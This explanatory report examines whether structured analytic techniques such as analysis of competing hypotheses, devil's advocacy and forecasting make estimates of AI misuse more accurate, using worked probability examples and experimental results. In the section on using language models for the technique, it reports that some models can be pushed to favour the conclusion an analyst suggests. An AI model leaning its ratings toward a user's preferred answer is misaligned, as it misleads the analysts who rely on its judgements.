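# Do structured analytic techniques make estimates of AI misuse more accurate?

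## What AI misuse estimates are and how their accuracy can be judged

An AI misuse estimate is a judgement about how many people will use an AI system to do harm, how often they will try and how much damage they will cause. AI companies need such estimates when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to build around it. A company might ask how many people will try to use its model in cyberattacks next year, and what those attacks will cost the victims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, includes cyberattacks in its definition of intentional misuse, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale disinformation, fraud, violent crime and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

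Companies usually have little evidence to go on. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem for decades, and their analysts have developed structured analytic techniques, which are fixed, written procedures for reasoning about uncertain evidence. An AI company could use these procedures too, but whether it should depends largely on whether they make estimates more accurate.

### The parts of a misuse estimate

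Nobody can answer the cyberattack question in one step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research group SaferAI, break it into four factors and multiply them:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 actors each try five times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. Multiplying these four factors gives an expected damage of $20 million a year. If a new model raises them to 300 actors, eight attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, the total rises to more than $86 million, although no factor has doubled. Errors also multiply. If an analyst estimates every factor at half its true value, the estimated total will be a sixteenth of the true total. If the four errors are independent and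 each is typically a factor of two, the total will typically be off by a factor of about four.

The formula also gives misleading results for a mixed group of attackers. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each make ten attempts a year, with a one-in-1,000 chance of success and $10,000 of damage per success. Ten skilled actors each make two attempts a year, with a one-in-five chance of success and $5 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $100,000 a year from the amateurs and $20 million from the skilled actors. An analyst who multiplies the 14 expected successes by the average damage figure for all 1,010 actors gets about $0.8 million instead of $20.1 million. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by building nine separate models, including one for ransomware and one for the disruption of infrastructure, and by grading attackers on a scale from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority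 operations of institutions with serious cyber capability).

The four factors build on two older ideas from intelligence work. Intent is whether an actor wants to do harm, and capability is whether the actor can. Someone with only one of the two adds nothing to the total. AI most directly affects capability, and the resulting increase in an actor's success, speed or reach is usually called uplift. Murray and colleagues distinguish between a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and access to bigger and better-defended victims. Uplift can also increase the number of actors, because some people have long wanted to do harm but lacked the skill.

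Evidence about capability is much easier to get than evidence about intent. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out three questions about any malicious use of an AI system: whether the system can do it, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. A company can work on the first two by testing the model before release, but it can't answer the third, which bears most directly on intent, until people are using the model. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* similarly warns analysts that adversaries' intentions and capabilities are hard to understand, "especially when either or both are concealed".

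Companies tend to measure what a model can do, which is the easy part to measure. As Murray and colleagues describe it, a typical safety framework sets a capability threshold, and a test result above the threshold triggers safeguards. The result doesn't show how many people will try to misuse the model or what they will achieve, so the company cannot work out how much risk its safeguards remove. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that assumptions about attackers routinely stay implicit or shift from one assessment to the next. Zhang wants developers to write those assumptions down before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. This matters most for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they cannot take a release back. A threat model is an explicit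 account of who might cause harm, by what steps, how often and how badly.

### Where structured techniques come from

Richards Heuer, the CIA officer behind the best-known structured analytic technique, came to it through a dispute over whether Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States, was genuine or a Soviet plant. The question split the CIA's operations staff for a decade from the mid-1960s. James Bruce, who later taught with Heuer, writes in the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer found the thousand-page case against Nosenko persuasive, then found the rebuttal even more persuasive. Heuer came to think that both sides had chosen evidence to suit a conclusion they already held.

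Heuer's remedy was analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst lists rival explanations, rates each piece of evidence against all of them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer helped to create a CIA course on deception after a 1984 conference, and his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* brought his ideas to a wider public. Bruce, a colleague, recalls that a graduate of the first course used ACH to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing that an accidental fire had wrecked its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. But Bruce chose this example in hindsight, and a single success doesn't show how often ACH works.

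Two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, made structured techniques central to intelligence analysis. The Iraq error was partly an error about intent. In *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard of RAND, a policy research institute, quote the official commission's finding that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". Congress responded to the two failures with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 required the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Section 1019 called for regular reviews of whether finished reports express uncertainty properly and separate evidence from assumption. These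 two sections name no technique except red teaming and leave it to judgement when to use it, although writers on intelligence often credit the Act with making structured techniques compulsory.

Analytic red teaming, the second family of techniques, assigns people to argue against an assessment or to reason as the adversary would. AI companies use "red teaming" differently, to mean attacking a model to find out what harmful behaviour it can be made to produce.

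The third family is pooled forecasts. An organiser asks several people for numerical probabilities and combines them by taking the average or median, or by giving more weight to people with better records. Some pools draw on superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were among the most accurate in large scored tournaments. RAND runs a Forecasting Initiative that gives policymakers pooled forecasts and the forecasters' written reasons (RAND, 2025). *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to the older techniques rather than a replacement.

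### What "more accurate" means

A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance may have judged well even if it doesn't happen. Accuracy has to be judged over many forecasts, and it has two parts. The first is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80%, about 80% occur. The second is how well the forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

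The standard measure, the Brier score, captures both. For each question, take the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

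Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If an event has true probability *q*, a forecast of *f* has an expected score of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *q*. A forecaster therefore cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

Suppose ten of 100 possible attacks will happen. One forecaster gives every attack a 10% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which attacks to prepare for, and she scores 0.09. A second forecaster gives 20 of the attacks a 40% chance, and eight of those happen. He gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and two of those happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but the 20 attacks he rated likelier include most of the ones that happen, so he gets a better score of about 0.068.

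Most parts of a misuse estimate are quantities. Analysts can turn a quantity into yes-or-no questions that can be scored, such as "Will detected attempts exceed 1,000 by December?" They can also give 90% ranges and check whether about nine in ten contain the true figure.

Estimates expressed in words are harder to score than numerical ones. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for US intelligence agencies, ties each probability phrase to a range. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, so if the event happens, the Brier score could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.04. The problem is worse for rare kinds of misuse. "Remote" covers 1% to 5%, a fivefold difference in expected damage, and the scale has no phrase for probabilities below 1%, where many of the gravest attacks may belong.

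### Accuracy and the other benefits

Advocates of structured techniques claim benefits besides accuracy. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls ACH a "proven process" that helps analysts avoid common errors, and also recommends it when they want to leave an audit trail of what they considered. Only a comparison with outcomes can test whether ACH makes estimates more accurate, but it can leave an audit trail even for an estimate that turns out badly wrong.

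*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reports that the agencies regularly grade samples of their finished work for quality but do not try to grade its accuracy. The study's own pilot review found that reports using the techniques generally considered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports did. Considering more outcomes is useful, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities assigned to them are accurate. In ODNI's directive, too, accuracy is only one of nine tradecraft standards. An analyst can meet others by describing sources well, arguing clearly and weighing alternatives, and still reach the wrong answer.

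Gustafson, in *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military*, defends the techniques mainly because they make reasoning transparent and defensible, which he holds would be worth having even if the gains in accuracy were modest. He also describes how transparency could improve accuracy. A traceable record lets reviewers return to a judgement once events have unfolded, and analysts improve when they get feedback. The argument is sound, but it depends on someone doing the review. An AI company that files its reasoning and never scores it gets no such feedback. Numerical estimates can also help before any outcome is known. Murray and colleagues publish theirs, despite wide uncertainty, partly so that experts can find the exact factor on which they disagree.

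### Why misuse is hard to score

The events that matter most are rare, and the Brier score barely separates good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophic attack has a one-in-1,000 chance on each of many occasions. A forecaster who knows this and always answers 0.1% can expect an average score of 0.000999, while one who always answers 0% can expect 0.001. Waiting to see whether an attack happens does not help much either. If one analyst puts the chance of a severe attack at 1% a year and another at 5%, ten years without one are only about one and a half times as probable under the first estimate as under the second, although the second implies five times the expected damage.

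People who misuse AI also try to hide it. If a company estimates that 500 people are abusing its model and its monitoring finds 120, either the estimate is about four times too high or the monitoring has missed about three-quarters of them, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. Goldstein and Sastry warn that selection effects distort any observation of behaviour that people mean to keep secret. The cases that come to light may differ from the rest, perhaps because careless actors are easier to catch. Heuer similarly writes that analysts should not expect to find ready evidence of deception if the deceiver has planned well. Finding no misuse in the logs is therefore weak evidence that nobody is attempting it.

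Defenders also change the outcome, often because of the forecast. Say an analyst puts the chance of a major fraud campaign at 80%, the company tightens its safeguards in response, and no campaign follows. The analyst receives a Brier penalty of 0.64 for a warning that may have been correct and useful. Conditional questions ("if the company releases the model without this safeguard, will there be a campaign?") avoid this unfairness, but the company takes only one of the two paths, so nobody observes the other. Uplift estimates have the same problem, because even a fully documented attack does not show whether the attacker would have managed without AI. Murray and colleagues therefore first estimate a baseline with little or no AI use and then measure the increase over it.

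Researchers who want clear accuracy scores therefore use substitutes: invented cases whose correct probability can be calculated from the figures supplied, political questions that resolve within months, and old assessments that later events have confirmed or refuted. Each resembles misuse estimation only in part. A company can also score the parts of its own estimates separately. It can score dozens of forecasts a year for detected attempts and success rates in controlled tests, but it may never be able to score one for the damage from the worst attack.

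## Analysis of competing hypotheses: its arithmetic and its trials

Invented cases give the clearest evidence about analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), because their correct probabilities can be calculated. Heuer designed ACH to break analysts' common habit of picking the explanation that seems most likely, checking whether the evidence supports it, and looking no further if it does. The evidence usually does support it, because most evidence that fits one explanation also fits others.

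### The eight steps

Suppose an account on an AI company's service asks the model for code that breaks into a widely used program. The person behind the account may be a criminal, or may be a security tester whom a client has authorised to look for weaknesses. An analyst who follows Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* would take eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally with colleagues from different backgrounds. The analyst drops a hypothesis only if evidence contradicts it, and keeps any that merely lack support. Heuer thinks that more than seven may be unmanageable.
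2. List the evidence for and against each hypothesis. The list includes assumptions, and also missing evidence, such as the absence of any mention of a client.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and marks it as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Refine the matrix by deleting items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they have no diagnostic value. The request for attack code is one of these, since criminals and testers both make such requests.
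5. Work down each column and count the marks against that hypothesis. The one with the fewest is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items, and what would follow if one of them were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
8. Name future events that would show that the assessment is going wrong, such as a complaint from a company that the account has attacked.

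Step 5 is the unusual one, because the analyst ignores evidence that favours a hypothesis. Heuer's reason is that anyone can list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, but one item that clearly contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. He treats the count as a rough ranking and tells analysts that they, not the matrix, must make the decision.

Later versions of ACH use numerical ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes one in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings. A hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, because its total is −2 and the other's is −1.

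### The scoring rule and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the multiplier for each clue

A clue's multiplier is how many times more likely the clue is under one hypothesis than under the other. A clue with a multiplier of 1 has no diagnostic value. The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common something is in general.

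In this example, which uses invented figures, every account asking for attack code belongs to either a criminal or an authorised tester. An analyst notices three things about one such account.

| Clue | Chance if criminal | Chance if tester | Multiplier | ACH score, criminal | ACH score, tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account is less than a week old | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The payment method hides the owner's name | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0 | −1 |
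| The user asks how to lock a victim's files | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | | 80 | 0 | −3 |

If the clues are independent within each group, the combined multiplier is 80. If 2% of such accounts are criminal, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 160 to 98, a probability of 62%. If only 0.1% are criminal, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 80 to 999, a probability of 7%.

Counting accounts gives the same answers and makes the reason easier to see. If 10,000 accounts ask for attack code and the base rate is 2%, 24 of the 200 criminal accounts show all three clues, and so do about 15 of the 9,800 testers. At a base rate of 0.1%, about one of the ten criminal accounts shows all three clues, but about 15 testers still do. A company that closed every account with all three clues would then shut out about 15 testers to stop about one criminal.

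Intelligence analysts can learn this way of counting quickly. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which analysts gave probabilities for two rival hypotheses and then chose between them. Before training, only 53% of the analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated likelier across eight problems. After brief training with diagrams that split a population into counted groups, 83% did.

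The ACH matrix is the same whether the base rate is 2% or 0.1%. The criminal hypothesis has no marks against it and the tester hypothesis has −3, so the analyst concludes both times that the account is probably criminal. But with these three clues, the criminal hypothesis is likelier only if more than about 1.2% of such accounts are criminal. Adding a row for the rarity of criminals doesn't solve the problem. The lowest rating is −2, which still leaves the criminal hypothesis ahead, and an analyst would probably give that rating to both base rates although one is twenty times the other. Even a rough estimate of the base rate would help the company more than another pass through the matrix.

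The scoring rule resembles Bayes' rule. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and the logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. Adding up negative marks would be a fair shortcut if "consistent" meant "almost certain under this hypothesis", if each mark stood for a fixed multiple, and if the analyst also added marks for a low base rate. But Mandel and colleagues point out that ACH doesn't clearly define consistency. An analyst could take it to mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. Heuer offers an option in which the analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule needs those probabilities, but ACH still has no step that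 combines them with a base rate.

Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also reverse the result. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three rate A −1 on each of its five items, for a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 readily, so B totals −6 and A ranks as more likely. The second uses −2 for two of B's three items and gets a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, so B totals −3 and ranks as more likely.

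Step 4 can remove useful evidence. New accounts are fairly common among both criminals and testers, so an analyst might delete that clue as undiagnostic, but doing so lowers the estimate from 62% to 45%.

Analysts can also count the same fact twice. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this mistake either. An analyst who lists the hidden payment once as "prepaid card" and again as "no name on file" will multiply the odds by four twice and get 87% instead of 62%.

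Mandel and colleagues suspect that the preference for contradicting evidence misapplies an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and no number of white swans can prove it. But most questions in intelligence are about a particular case, such as who is behind an account, and a single fact rarely rules out an answer. Evidence in favour of a hypothesis therefore deserves weight too.

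### The trial with 50 analysts

These flaws might not matter if ACH still led analysts to better answers. In the main trial of whether it does, 50 analysts on a training course at a UK intelligence organisation agreed to take part. On average they were 28 years old and had 14 months' experience. The researchers chose 25 at random to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it on a test problem. The other 25 worked on the problem however they liked and learned ACH afterwards. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, analysed their written working.

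The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 features was in each tribe and which of these features the man had. For example, 90% of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda. A fictional truth serum guaranteed that the information about him was accurate. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

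The answer to this problem depends on the base rates, which are the sizes of the tribes. An analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored those sizes would have put Acanda first, at 36%, slightly ahead of Conda, although Acanda is the least likely of the four tribes once the sizes are included.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
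| Average gap between stated and correct probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between ratings of clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on a few items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

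ACH did not help analysts choose the right tribe, and neither group did much better than chance, which would have produced about six correct answers in 25. The ACH group's probabilities were further from the correct ones on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 better with ACH to 0.11 worse. The trial therefore doesn't show that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it makes a large benefit unlikely on problems of this kind.

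The trial also had limited power to detect a difference between the groups, because the analysts' probabilities contained little information about which tribe was more likely. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to sum to one and then shuffled them at random among the tribes, the average error rose only from 0.13 to 0.16.

ACH did make analysts better at judging the clues. Mandel and colleagues compared both groups' ratings of each clue's usefulness with how much the clue actually improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. However, analysts in the ACH group who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas in the other group better ratings went with smaller errors. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows helps analysts compare clues, but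 that analysts lose the benefit when they add up a few coarse scores.

Most of the ACH group did not fully follow the technique. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as the rule requires, while 19 counted the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues found that only one analyst applied the ratings consistently across the evidence. Intelligence organisations also change the rule. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook has analysts score how likely each item would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so that supporting evidence counts. The trial therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it. Stricter use might give different results, but it would still leave out the base rates.

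### Correcting and averaging the answers

Adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards with simple arithmetic helped much more than ACH did. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%, so Mandel and colleagues replaced each set with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed almost all of the difference between the two groups. Dividing each probability by the set's total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

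The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities across all 50 analysts. The error fell to 0.09, 61% below its starting value. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent didn't improve on a plain average.

The 61% fall in error overstates how much the analysts knew. When Mandel and colleagues averaged random numbers in the same way, the error fell by a similar amount. Averaged random answers settle at about 25% for each tribe, which in this problem gives an error of only about 0.13. Ignoring the evidence and calling the four tribes equally likely could therefore account for most of the fall from 0.23 to 0.09. Some of the gain did come from what the analysts knew, because averaging also improved the order in which they ranked the tribes but did not improve the order of the random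 answers.

How much averaging helps also depends on the problem. If the correct probabilities had been 97% for one tribe and 1% for each of the others, answering 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 0.36. Many questions about misuse are similarly lopsided, because the harmful explanation is often rare. A single problem can't show how well averaging works in general. Forecasting tournaments give a better test because they include hundreds of questions.

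### Trials on bias and on uncertain evidence

Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports a favourite explanation. Several experiments have measured this bias instead of accuracy. Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people evidence in stages, with later items supporting a hypothesis that earlier ones had counted against. ACH reduced the bias among people without analytic experience but not among those with it, who were less biased to begin with. Dhami and colleagues note that the sample was very small and that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

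Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose which further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, so there was little bias toward guilt for ACH to correct. The groups' ratings of his guilt did not differ, and only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix.

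Working analysts may not need much correcting either. In a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides when choosing between two hypotheses. About 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and about 15% relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, almost all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, but only a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence did. Participants used their own strategies rather than assigned ones, so the difference may reflect the people as much as the strategies.

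The layout of the matrix may matter as well. In a companion experiment, 161 students and staff at a UK university judged the same kind of problem from Heuer's ACH matrix, which has hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, from a matrix with the rows and columns swapped, or from paragraphs of text. Those who saw the swapped matrix were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. Heuer's matrix did no better than plain text. A company that uses ACH could easily swap its rows and columns, but one experiment, mostly on students, is weak evidence that this would help.

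All these trials used clear evidence, but real evidence is vaguer. Karvetski and Mandel therefore designed six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. According to a background check, one answer was "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants had letter and number grades for reliability, as in NATO intelligence reports. The 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online. Each first stated the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so Karvetski and Mandel could use Bayes' rule to work out what each person's own figures implied.

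Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks one informant is right 55% of the time and the other 95% of the time. The background check and the less reliable informant point to a street artist, and the more reliable informant points to a gang member. By Bayes' rule, this participant should put the chance of a gang member at 84%.

ACH users came no closer to these implied probabilities than people who used no technique. Both groups were much too cautious. Their own figures implied probabilities an average of 33 percentage points from 50%, but their answers were only 13 points from it. Some cases were mirror images, so a consistent person should have given mirrored answers. Their answers were off by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 points without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. When ACH users considered evidence no better than a coin toss,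 they still gave it about a third of the weight they gave to certain evidence.

The participants in this trial were not analysts, they learned ACH from a single slide, and the cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel could measure only whether each person's answers were internally consistent. In another 2020 experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, people acting as analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their answers were less coherent after ACH, and averages of their answers were less accurate.

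### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers of this research have reached opposite conclusions. In his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence that ACH works. He wrote in a 2017 article on the same subject that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base". In a 2000 paper highlighted by the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, had compared ACH with less formal approaches and reported a significant advantage for ACH.

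Mandel and colleagues reject Coulthart's conclusion, arguing that the studies available to him were small, often lacked a proper comparison group, and almost never measured accuracy. The larger trials came later. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which covers six experiments, concludes that ACH does little or nothing overall to improve the quality of judgement and may even harm it, although parts of the technique may help. The review advises intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory.

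The case against ACH on accuracy rests largely on one group of researchers. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, is an author of both papers on the 50 analysts, both 2020 experiments on probability judgements and the 2024 review. Whitesmith and Maegherman's group worked separately from him and also found no benefit, but their studies mostly concerned bias.

The two sides agree more about ACH's parts than about the method as a whole. Coulthart found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. That fits the trial with 50 analysts, in which ACH improved ratings of the clues but applying its scoring rule did not produce better answers.

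Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence problems are much messier than a puzzle about four tribes. Analysts seldom have exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses, and someone may be trying to deceive them. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was unrealistic, but reply that a technique that does not help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one, and might do more harm there.

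That reply works well against the scoring rule, since vague evidence is harder to score than exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel's trial, which used vaguer evidence, also showed no benefit. The reply is weaker against the first step of ACH. Heuer wrote that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that they cannot reach the right answer if it is not on their list. The trial with 50 analysts supplied the complete list, and all 25 people in the comparison group wrote down all four tribes without help, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss. An analyst who considers only criminals and authorised testers will misjudge a curious student's account, however carefully they calculate.

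### ACH with AI models

Language models could make ACH much quicker by proposing hypotheses and filling in the matrix. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested something close to the first use. They took 988 cases from sources such as research papers, accident investigations and financial reports, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models each proposed hypotheses worth investigating, once directly and once after choosing from a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH and brainstorming. Another model compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

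The techniques helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost 60, while more than 360 points separated the best model from the worst. A model's starting strength did not predict whether it would gain. Some models may have lost points because they shortened their lists of candidate hypotheses as they worked through the techniques, which defeats the purpose of ACH's first step. Zhong and colleagues scored how good the hypotheses looked from the evidence, but did not check whether they were true or test ACH separately from the other 11 techniques. Several of the models now have newer versions, so a company would need to test the model it plans to use.

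Another risk is that a model filling in the matrix may favour the answer the analyst suggests. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports a test of 14 leading models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards another one. If the same is true of matrices, an analyst who tells a model that an account looks criminal may get back ratings that lean towards that answer, and the tidy rows would make the bias hard to notice. An analyst could check for it by having the model fill in the matrix twice, naming a different hypothesis as the suspected one each time, and comparing the results.

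*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that lets an analyst write two competing five-year judgements and check both against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it through worked scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that a tool is useful but not that it makes judgements more accurate. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysing public information, finds that evaluation in the field lags far behind demonstrations and that tests with human analysts are largely absent. A problem like the four tribes would be an easy place to start. Researchers could vary the base rates, have people and models solve each version with and without ACH, and score every answer against Bayes' rule.

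## Experiments on red teaming, devil's advocacy and role play

With ACH, analysts challenge their own explanations. In analytic red teaming, other people challenge them, either by arguing against an assessment or by reasoning as the adversary would. In the 1976 "Team B" exercise, for example, outside experts argued against the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength. Red teaming can also mean attacking an AI model to test it, but this provides little evidence about who will try to misuse the model.

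Suppose an AI company expects few fraud gangs to use its new voice model. One employee could argue that many will and look for weak assumptions in the company's reasoning. Another could play a gang leader and decide whether to switch to the model. Researchers have mostly tested these two activities separately, and they have measured different things.

### Arguing against an assessment

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the group's preferred view, whatever that person privately thinks. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for an alternative. Valacich and Schwenk look back on more than 20 years of research in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* and conclude that both techniques improve a group's performance compared with relying on unopposed expert advice. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two techniques in 25 groups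 working on a complex planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

Coulthart's review, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, rated ACH favourably and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. It concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. Evidence from real organisations is less clear. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) pools data from 78 articles on disagreements about company strategy and describes four decades of inconsistent findings.

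Better assumptions would help an AI company, because a threat model contains many of them. A devil's advocate might ask why the company believes that amateurs will give up after a few refusals, or that gangs will not pay for a subscription. But better assumptions don't guarantee a more accurate estimate. Suppose the company estimates that 200 gangs will use the model, the advocate argues for 400, and the group settles on 300. If the true figure is 150, the exercise has made the estimate less accurate. An advocate who is always told to argue that the risk is higher will tend to push estimates up, even when they are already too high. A company could reduce this problem by assigning a second advocate to argue that the risk is lower.

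Assigned critics may also have less influence than people who really disagree. Charlan Nemeth compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups that included a devil's advocate who made the same arguments. Sincere dissent increased the number and quality of the groups' solutions, while groups with a devil's advocate did little better than groups with no dissenter (Varol, 2018). In an earlier experiment by Nemeth, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains this by saying that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

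Nemeth's results do not flatly contradict the older experiments, because Nemeth counted and rated solutions, while the older experiments often compared devil's advocacy with expert advice and judged the resulting decisions. Neither approach shows whether a group's probabilities would become more accurate. An AI company can still apply Nemeth's finding with little effort. Before it assigns anyone to disagree, it can ask which employees already think the estimate is wrong and have them write the opposing case.

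### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. An AI company might ask its staff to imagine that, a year after the release, a gang has used the voice model to rob thousands of pensioners, and to work out how it happened.

Supporters of the premortem often cite the psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 study behind the claim did not assess the quality of the reasons people gave. The study therefore can't show that more of the reasons were correct.

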